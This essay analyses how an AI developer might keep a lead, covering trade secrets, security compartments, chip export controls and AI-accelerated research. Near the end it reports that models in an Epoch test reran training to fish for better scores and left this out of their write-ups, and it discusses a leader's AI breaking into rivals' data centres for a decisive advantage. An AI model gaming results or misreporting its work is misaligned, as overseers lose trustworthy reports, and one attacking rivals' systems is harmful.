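Non-competes keep some people in their jobs. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on them in 1985, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors in the state then became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect is modest, and a rival offering someone $100 million could probably wait a year for a non-compete to expire.

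In California, a leader can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but it needs evidence that someone took or used them, because the state's courts reject the argument that a departing employee will inevitably use what they know. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

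A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI, but she allowed xAI to file an amended one. Proving that an employee took files is much easier than proving that the new employer asked for them or used them.

A stronger case can be expensive for the new employer. Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, sued Uber in 2017, accusing it of using secrets that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had taken with him. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential technology. Lawsuits may also deter others. In a 2009 study of the semiconductor industry, Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Rosemarie Ziedonis found that companies known for suing over patents lost less knowledge to rivals when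 their inventors left.

### How security slows the leader

The main defence for algorithmic secrets is to divide them into compartments, so that each employee knows only some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's five security levels to these secrets and recommend stricter compartments at each level from 2 upwards. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, screening of new staff and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

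Most companies could put up with these measures, but the higher levels would change how people work and live. At level 4, staff would work remotely only from approved places, report certain relationships and take compulsory holidays, during which colleagues might notice irregularities. Secure areas would have no wireless internet. Level 5 rules out remote work on protected secrets and may require staff to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A developer might need government help with vetting at these levels.

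An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal one compartment's secrets to staff in another. A developer can restrict the code the assistant can search, but that makes it less useful for research.

In the catching-up model, security measures widen the capability gap, T/A, only if they slow the follower's absorption (φ) by a larger percentage than the leader's own progress (g). Halving φ alone raises T/A from 1.5 to 2. If the same measures also slow the leader's research by 20%, T/A rises only to 1.8. The time lag still grows, from 4.9 to 8.8 months, because the frontier is moving more slowly.

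A leader has more to lose from slower research when it has an equal rival. If both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index and one slows by 20%, after a year it falls 2.8 points behind, or about two and a half months of progress. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason not to adopt level 4 alone, even if both would prefer that everyone adopted it.

The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that strong security was necessary against states and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity experts doubted that these measures were necessary or cost-effective.

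A developer can limit the burden of security by protecting its weights more strictly than its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Its researchers could keep talking fairly freely, but a state would find it easier to steal the company's methods for building models than the models themselves.

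## Can a leader or its government keep rivals short of computing power?

A follower that steals or rediscovers a leader's methods still needs chips to use them, and chips are much easier to withhold than ideas. A leading company can reserve a lot of compute before its rivals do, but it can't buy all of it. A government can ban chip sales to foreign rivals. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and China has far less compute as a result. Even so, China's best models are only four to eight months behind.

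### Why compute is easier to withhold

Unlike an idea, a chip that is training one developer's model can't train another's. Developers also need huge numbers of chips. The largest AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

A rival that can't buy new chips will fall behind even if it keeps all its old ones, because the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a training run that matched the largest of its day would be about one-seventeenth the size of the largest two years later.

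Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. These companies all depend on American technology, and the US government uses that dependence to set conditions even on sales between two foreign companies.

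### Buying ahead of rivals

Developers reserve compute through multi-year contracts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That is more than six years of revenue at Anthropic's current rate. The big technology companies are buying on a similar scale. The 2026 spending plans that Fortune reported in October for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

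New chip factories take years to build, so near-term supply is almost fixed. If Anthropic has already reserved a chip for next year, a newcomer can't have it. But Anthropic may have to pay for its chips even if its revenue is lower than expected, so a developer that orders too many to keep rivals short could ruin itself.

A developer can also get a whole site for itself. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs Anthropic's models, and it became the largest in the world in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. It then had as much compute as 300,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute.)

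Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, although TSMC manufactures their chips as well as Nvidia's. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply up to a million of its chips to Anthropic, a competitor in which it owns shares. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models. Google and SpaceXAI evidently preferred the income to keeping a competitor short of compute.

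### When a leader can outbid a newcomer

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist will often pay more to keep a rival out than the rival will pay to get in. Their argument is about patents, but it also applies to scarce chips.

Suppose one developer has the market to itself and earns 100. A batch of chips that would let one newcomer compete comes up for sale. If the newcomer gets the chips, the two companies will earn 40 each. The newcomer will therefore pay at most 40 for them, while the incumbent will pay up to 60 to avoid losing that much in earnings. The incumbent can win by bidding slightly over 40, which leaves it with almost 60 instead of the 40 it would earn if it had to compete.

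The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because competition lowers prices, and two competitors together earn less than one monopolist. In general, the incumbent wins if

M > D₁ + D₂

where M is the monopolist's profit, and D₁ and D₂ are what the incumbent and the newcomer would earn in competition. Here 100 is greater than 40 + 40. The incumbent doesn't even need to use the chips. Gilbert and Newbery pointed out that a monopolist might patent an invention just to stop others from using it.

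The argument fails if there is more than one batch. If there are two and either would let in a newcomer, the incumbent would have to pay more than 80 for both to protect 60. Every new chip factory adds another batch, and high prices encourage chipmakers to build more factories. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, and several companies have held the record. If total supply grew at that pace, an incumbent would have to double its purchases every seven months to keep its share.

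It also fails if the newcomer brings in new customers. If the two companies' products differed enough for each to earn 55, the newcomer would pay up to 55 for the chips, while the incumbent would pay only up to 45.

In any case, AI has no monopolist. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI each earn a profit of 40, and that a third equal competitor would reduce everyone's profit to 20. The newcomer would pay up to 20 for the chips it needs to enter. Anthropic and OpenAI would each pay up to 20 to keep it out, because that is how much profit each would lose. Together they could easily outbid it, but each would prefer the other to pay, and an agreement to share the cost would probably break competition law.

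Chipmakers have little reason to help one developer corner the market, since they would then have a single customer that could demand lower prices. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) describes how Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without having to know which customer would win.

Competition law also limits exclusive deals. In 1912 the US government made the aluminium producer Alcoa give up contracts in which power companies had promised not to supply electricity to other aluminium makers. A company that simply pays more is harder to stop. A competing sawmill accused the timber company Weyerhaeuser of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business and won at trial, but the US Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2007. The court said the sawmill had to prove that Weyerhaeuser had paid so much that it lost money on its own products, and that it would probably recover the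 loss later. A developer accused of overpaying for chips to shut out rivals could probably defend itself if it used them all, but would have more trouble if it left them idle.

### US controls on chips

A government can forbid the sale of computing power to foreign rivals instead of having to outbid them for it. But export controls protect all of its own developers equally, so they may help Anthropic and OpenAI stay ahead of DeepSeek without helping Anthropic get ahead of OpenAI.

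The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. It has changed them many times.

| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to slightly weaker chips and to more countries | Tighter |
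| December 2024 | HBM added | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system announced, the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for many data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, and for chip sales to five more countries | Tighter |

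Nvidia got around the first set of export rules by designing slightly weaker chips for China, including the H800, on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. BIS closed this and other loopholes in 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Nvidia then designed the even weaker H20, but it sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

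Nvidia's H200 chip calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Donald Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, sales of a chip to China and Macau could be no more than half of its US sales, every shipment had to be tested in the US, and buyers had to stop unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Sending the chips through the US also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

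Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as negligible in July, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinising them. In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

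Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or 80,000 chips if each cost about $30,000. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping them without giving a reason and left them out of its next forecast, as Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

The policy has also divided the US government. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). When BIS tightened the rules in November, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing them (press release, 2026).

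The November rule deals mainly with rented chips. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their own data centres abroad, as BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed. But they could rent the same chips from somebody else's data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

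The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small experiments, but not for a frontier training run, which takes tens of thousands.

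The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. As of early December 2026, the US still allows Nvidia to apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia isn't shipping any. The January rule never covered Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips.

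### How far behind China is in compute

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, has one of China's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its compute from satellite images. They counted the cooling units, worked out how much heat and therefore power the buildings could handle, and used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips were inside. They estimate that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips are running there.

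One 910C is worth about three-quarters of an H100, so the Horinger site has the compute of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true figure for Horinger could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, already had the compute of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, so Horinger is more than two years behind the largest American sites.

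The gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months until then, Horinger's share would fall to about 3%.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total output in 2026 is even further behind Nvidia's than Horinger is behind the world's largest site. Comparing two sites is a poor way to measure total compute, and Horinger contains only Huawei chips.

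| Output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 times |
| Average compute per chip, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 | 7 times |
| Total compute, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. The rest will use slower memory or stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, also can't buy ASML's best chipmaking machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

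China has plenty of room and power for more chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the US, across data centres of every kind. China thus has over 40% of the American capacity, far more than its share of advanced chips.

Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all of these add up to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much AI people in China use, is 2.8 million, though it involves more guesswork. Chip companies have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022, according to Epoch AI data in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* China would therefore have access to roughly a seventh of the total.

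### How Chinese developers get around the shortage

Smuggling is probably one of the main ways rivals get around limits on AI chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is almost nine times the power of the chips at Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between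 Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

That gap includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and normally only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. They sell data on the chip industry and share part of their evidence only with subscribers, so outsiders can check the trade figures more easily than the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

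Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end is less than Huawei's annual output, and the high end is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China uses. Moonshot AI expects much slower releases if it loses its overseas computing, so rented chips probably matter a great deal, at least to that company.

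The November rule has already disrupted this supply. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for data centres there on hold. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the US and use them from China.

Chinese developers also get more out of each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* mentions two methods: processing many users' requests together, and using separate chips for reading a question and writing the answer, since the two jobs need different amounts of memory. Both save compute, but American developers can use them too and have more chips.

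Better algorithms can't make up for the whole shortage of compute. If they halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would need algorithms almost two years ahead to match it. Chinese developers aren't ahead in algorithms, but as followers they can copy much of the leader's work. This helps explain why their models are months behind even though their largest data centres are years behind.

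Huawei's chips have so far been more useful for running models than for training them. SemiAnalysis reports that they delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still produced most of its answers on Western hardware at the time. By December 2026, however, DeepSeek said that Huawei's new Ascend 950 was already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode.

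Training is moving to Chinese chips too, though more slowly. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the first training runs on them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Chinese developers can already train very large models without Nvidia's chips, though not necessarily the best models. They still have a reason to prefer Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

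### Holding China back or making it self-reliant

Supporters of export controls argue that China can't replace the chips it is losing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute China has now, those chips would also have more than doubled its total.

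The performance of Chinese models seems to contradict this. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months as evidence that leads in AI don't last. The controls were in force throughout that period. But a small percentage gap in test scores can represent many months of progress, and some of the Chinese models ran on chips that Nvidia had sold legally before BIS closed the loopholes. Chips stay useful for years, so a ban may not have its full effect until the old ones are too few for the next generation of models.

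Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a large market without Nvidia, which subsidies could not do. Castellano (2026) makes this argument about Huawei and its smaller competitor Cambricon in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. More customers bring in money for research, and more programmers working with Huawei's chips will improve the software. Huang also called giving up the Chinese market a disservice to the US.

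Nvidia and Huawei both have a financial interest in this argument. In August 2025, according to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. A year later, Huawei was still on track to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

For now, Huawei has enough customers but too little memory and advanced manufacturing capacity, and extra demand can't quickly supply either. This weakens the critics' argument that export controls help Huawei by sending it customers. Lifting the controls might not give Nvidia the market back, either. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even after Washington had approved them, which suggests that it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips whatever the US does. SemiAnalysis compares this to the 2010s, when China shut out Google and built up its own internet companies.

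The critics have a stronger case over a longer period. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. It still expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it could get from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

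The controls are therefore more useful to the US if the most important advances in AI come before about 2030. If those advances come later, China may no longer need American chips by then, and may have learned to train good models with fewer chips.

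## Can a leader pull ahead by using its own AI for research?

A leader that uses its best model for AI research can progress faster, and Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace within a year, largely by doing this. The extra speed widens the capability gap but doesn't by itself put the leader more months ahead, because followers build similar models a little later and then speed up too. The lead in months grows if followers lack the chips or models to do the same.

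### How the feedback works

Developers already use models to write code, run experiments and check results. A better model can do more of this work, so the developer finishes the next model sooner, and the cycle repeats. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this cycle into three steps: a more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which produces a still more capable model.

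AI speeds up research less if some of the work stays slow. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast. Ten hours of work would then take five and a half, so research would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research could be at most twice as fast, because people would still have to decide what to study and interpret the results.

The second link depends on chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. In a simple economic model, labour (L) and compute for experiments (C) matter equally, and research output is

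S = √(L × C)

With the same chips, a developer then needs four times the labour to double its output.

The third link weakens as ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up the usual doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A developer that speeds up its research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

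### Why faster research may not add months

Suppose two developers each gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and the leader is three months ahead. When the leader reaches 100 points, its model doubles the pace of its research. The follower builds an equally good model three months later, and its pace doubles too.

| Months after the leader's speed-up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Time lag |
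|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96.5 | 3.5 points | 3 months |
| 3 | 107 | 100 | 7 points | 3 months |
| 12 | 128 | 121 | 7 points | 3 months |

The capability gap doubles in the first three months and then stops growing. The time lag never changes, because the follower reaches each stage three months after the leader.

The gap keeps growing if each improvement speeds up research again. Suppose the pace doubles with each 14 points gained. The leader needs six months for the first 14 points, three months for the next 14 and six weeks for the 14 after that. After ten and a half months, it has 142 points and the follower has 121. The follower is still three months behind, but the 21-point gap would have taken a year and a half to cover at the original pace.

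The lag itself grows only if something keeps the follower from repeating what the leader did. If a chip shortage meant that the follower's pace rose by only half when it got the better model, it would be six months behind a year later. Rising returns would then widen the lag further, because a slower follower would also take longer to reach each subsequent speed-up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

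The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a leader's research and development (R&D) is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

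METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers the company's unreleased models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
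| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's models also now score near the maximum on many tests, which makes further progress hard to measure.

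METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR called this share substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

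Anthropic was more cautious in public, putting the speed-up from AI at less than double in its August risk report (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

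Followers would have had trouble seeing the acceleration from outside. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, but no other change of pace. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.) The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

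### How much faster the researchers have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because better methods get more out of each chip. If both used to contribute equally and only the methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast as before for the overall rate to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

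Under the square-root formula, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure.

By the same arithmetic, for total progress to reach four times the old pace, methods would have to improve seven times as fast. That would take 49 times the research labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could build on itself very quickly, because better models would keep multiplying the labour. A chip shortage could prevent this even if the models kept improving.

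### A late catch-up instead of a feedback loop

Anthropic may have sped up partly by adopting a method that OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, the frontier's pace of 14 points a year began with the first reasoning models, while models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by splitting this trend by company, and found that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025.

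Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024. If AI assistance caused the second doubling, it is odd that the whole frontier didn't double its pace twice, to four times the original. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic had begun using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, later than OpenAI did.

METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025 is partly compatible with nostalgebraist's account, but the two differ on why Anthropic's progress is still fast. METR's judgement deserves more weight because it saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. A one-off gain from a new method is still a serious possibility, though, and such a gain would spread to followers like any other advance.

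On either account, Anthropic's faster progress has so far brought it level with OpenAI. The two companies' best public models are tied. If Anthropic had started level in October 2025 and then gained 28 points in a year to OpenAI's 14, it would now be 14 points ahead, which is a year of ordinary progress.

### What the models can and can't do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks by themselves. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) stresses that these were delegated tasks. Researchers presumably delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so the agents would probably do worse on the rest of the researchers'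 work.

The agents' success varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A researcher can leave an agent to watch a training run overnight, but has to check its more difficult programming and often redo it.

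Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new post-training method without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Epoch then compared their results with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

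On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the extra time, Epoch put the figure at only 15%, which Sol apparently achieved by reusing older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out.

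Models had trouble implementing SDPO even when they seemed to know the method. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, scored highest with a partial copy of the method but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that models still have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

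The test covers a single invention, and people had already shown that a good answer existed, so it can't measure how often models would succeed across AI research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on more varied work, including planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of Epoch's requirements.

These results are consistent with METR's estimate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". A model that can't invent a good training method can still help a skilled researcher test five in the time it used to take to test one. For now, a leader needs both its models and its best people, so a rival can still hurt the leader by hiring those people.

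### Could the lead become decisive?

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. The answer depends partly on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a leader a few months ahead could finish before any follower begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could have either outcome.

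Growth models try to estimate how fast a takeoff might be. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that better algorithms mean proportionally more research. Let r be the number of times algorithms double in quality for each doubling of all the research done so far. Algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to

A^(1 − 1/r)

where A is their present quality. If r is greater than 1, better algorithms speed up research by more than harder ideas slow it down, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

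| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a more detailed model of this kind in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, also notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months.

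METR's findings persuaded Davidson that full automation of AI research was much closer, but only moderately raised Davidson's confidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of the pace, mostly from extra labour, rules out the view that a lack of compute for experiments prevents any large speed-up. But compute could still become the bottleneck later, and some new algorithms may only work in larger training runs than a developer can yet afford. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

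Cotra is more alarmed and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a slower projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both projections extrapolate far from a short run of data.

Even on Cotra's timetable, takeoff would last a year, and followers could enter it before the leader had finished. Anthropic has no measurable lead over OpenAI, and the best Chinese developers are four to eight months behind. The danger for followers is that the capability gap could widen during takeoff. In the example where research keeps speeding up, a three-month lag soon equalled a year and a half of ordinary progress. A leader that far ahead might, for instance, be able to break into a rival's data centres and stop its research.

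But it would have to do so within those three months. Better AI can find a weakness in a rival's software within days, but new chip factories take years to build, even if the AI designs them perfectly. A short lead is therefore more likely to be decisive if the leader can win with software alone. The leader would also have to know it was ahead, be willing to attack, and trust its AI to carry out the attack.

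### Rivals use the same tools

A follower can often buy access to a model as good as the leader's before it can build one. A company in Europe can pay for Claude or GPT, and a Chinese company can download an open-weight model or buy access through a reseller. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models and found fast progress in abilities useful for AI research.

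Selling the model early can even shorten the follower's lag. If the leader in the first example sold its 100-point model immediately, the follower's research would also double in pace right away. The capability gap would stay at 3.5 points, which is a lag of only six weeks at the new pace. If the leader kept the model to itself until the follower had built its own, the lag would stay at three months.

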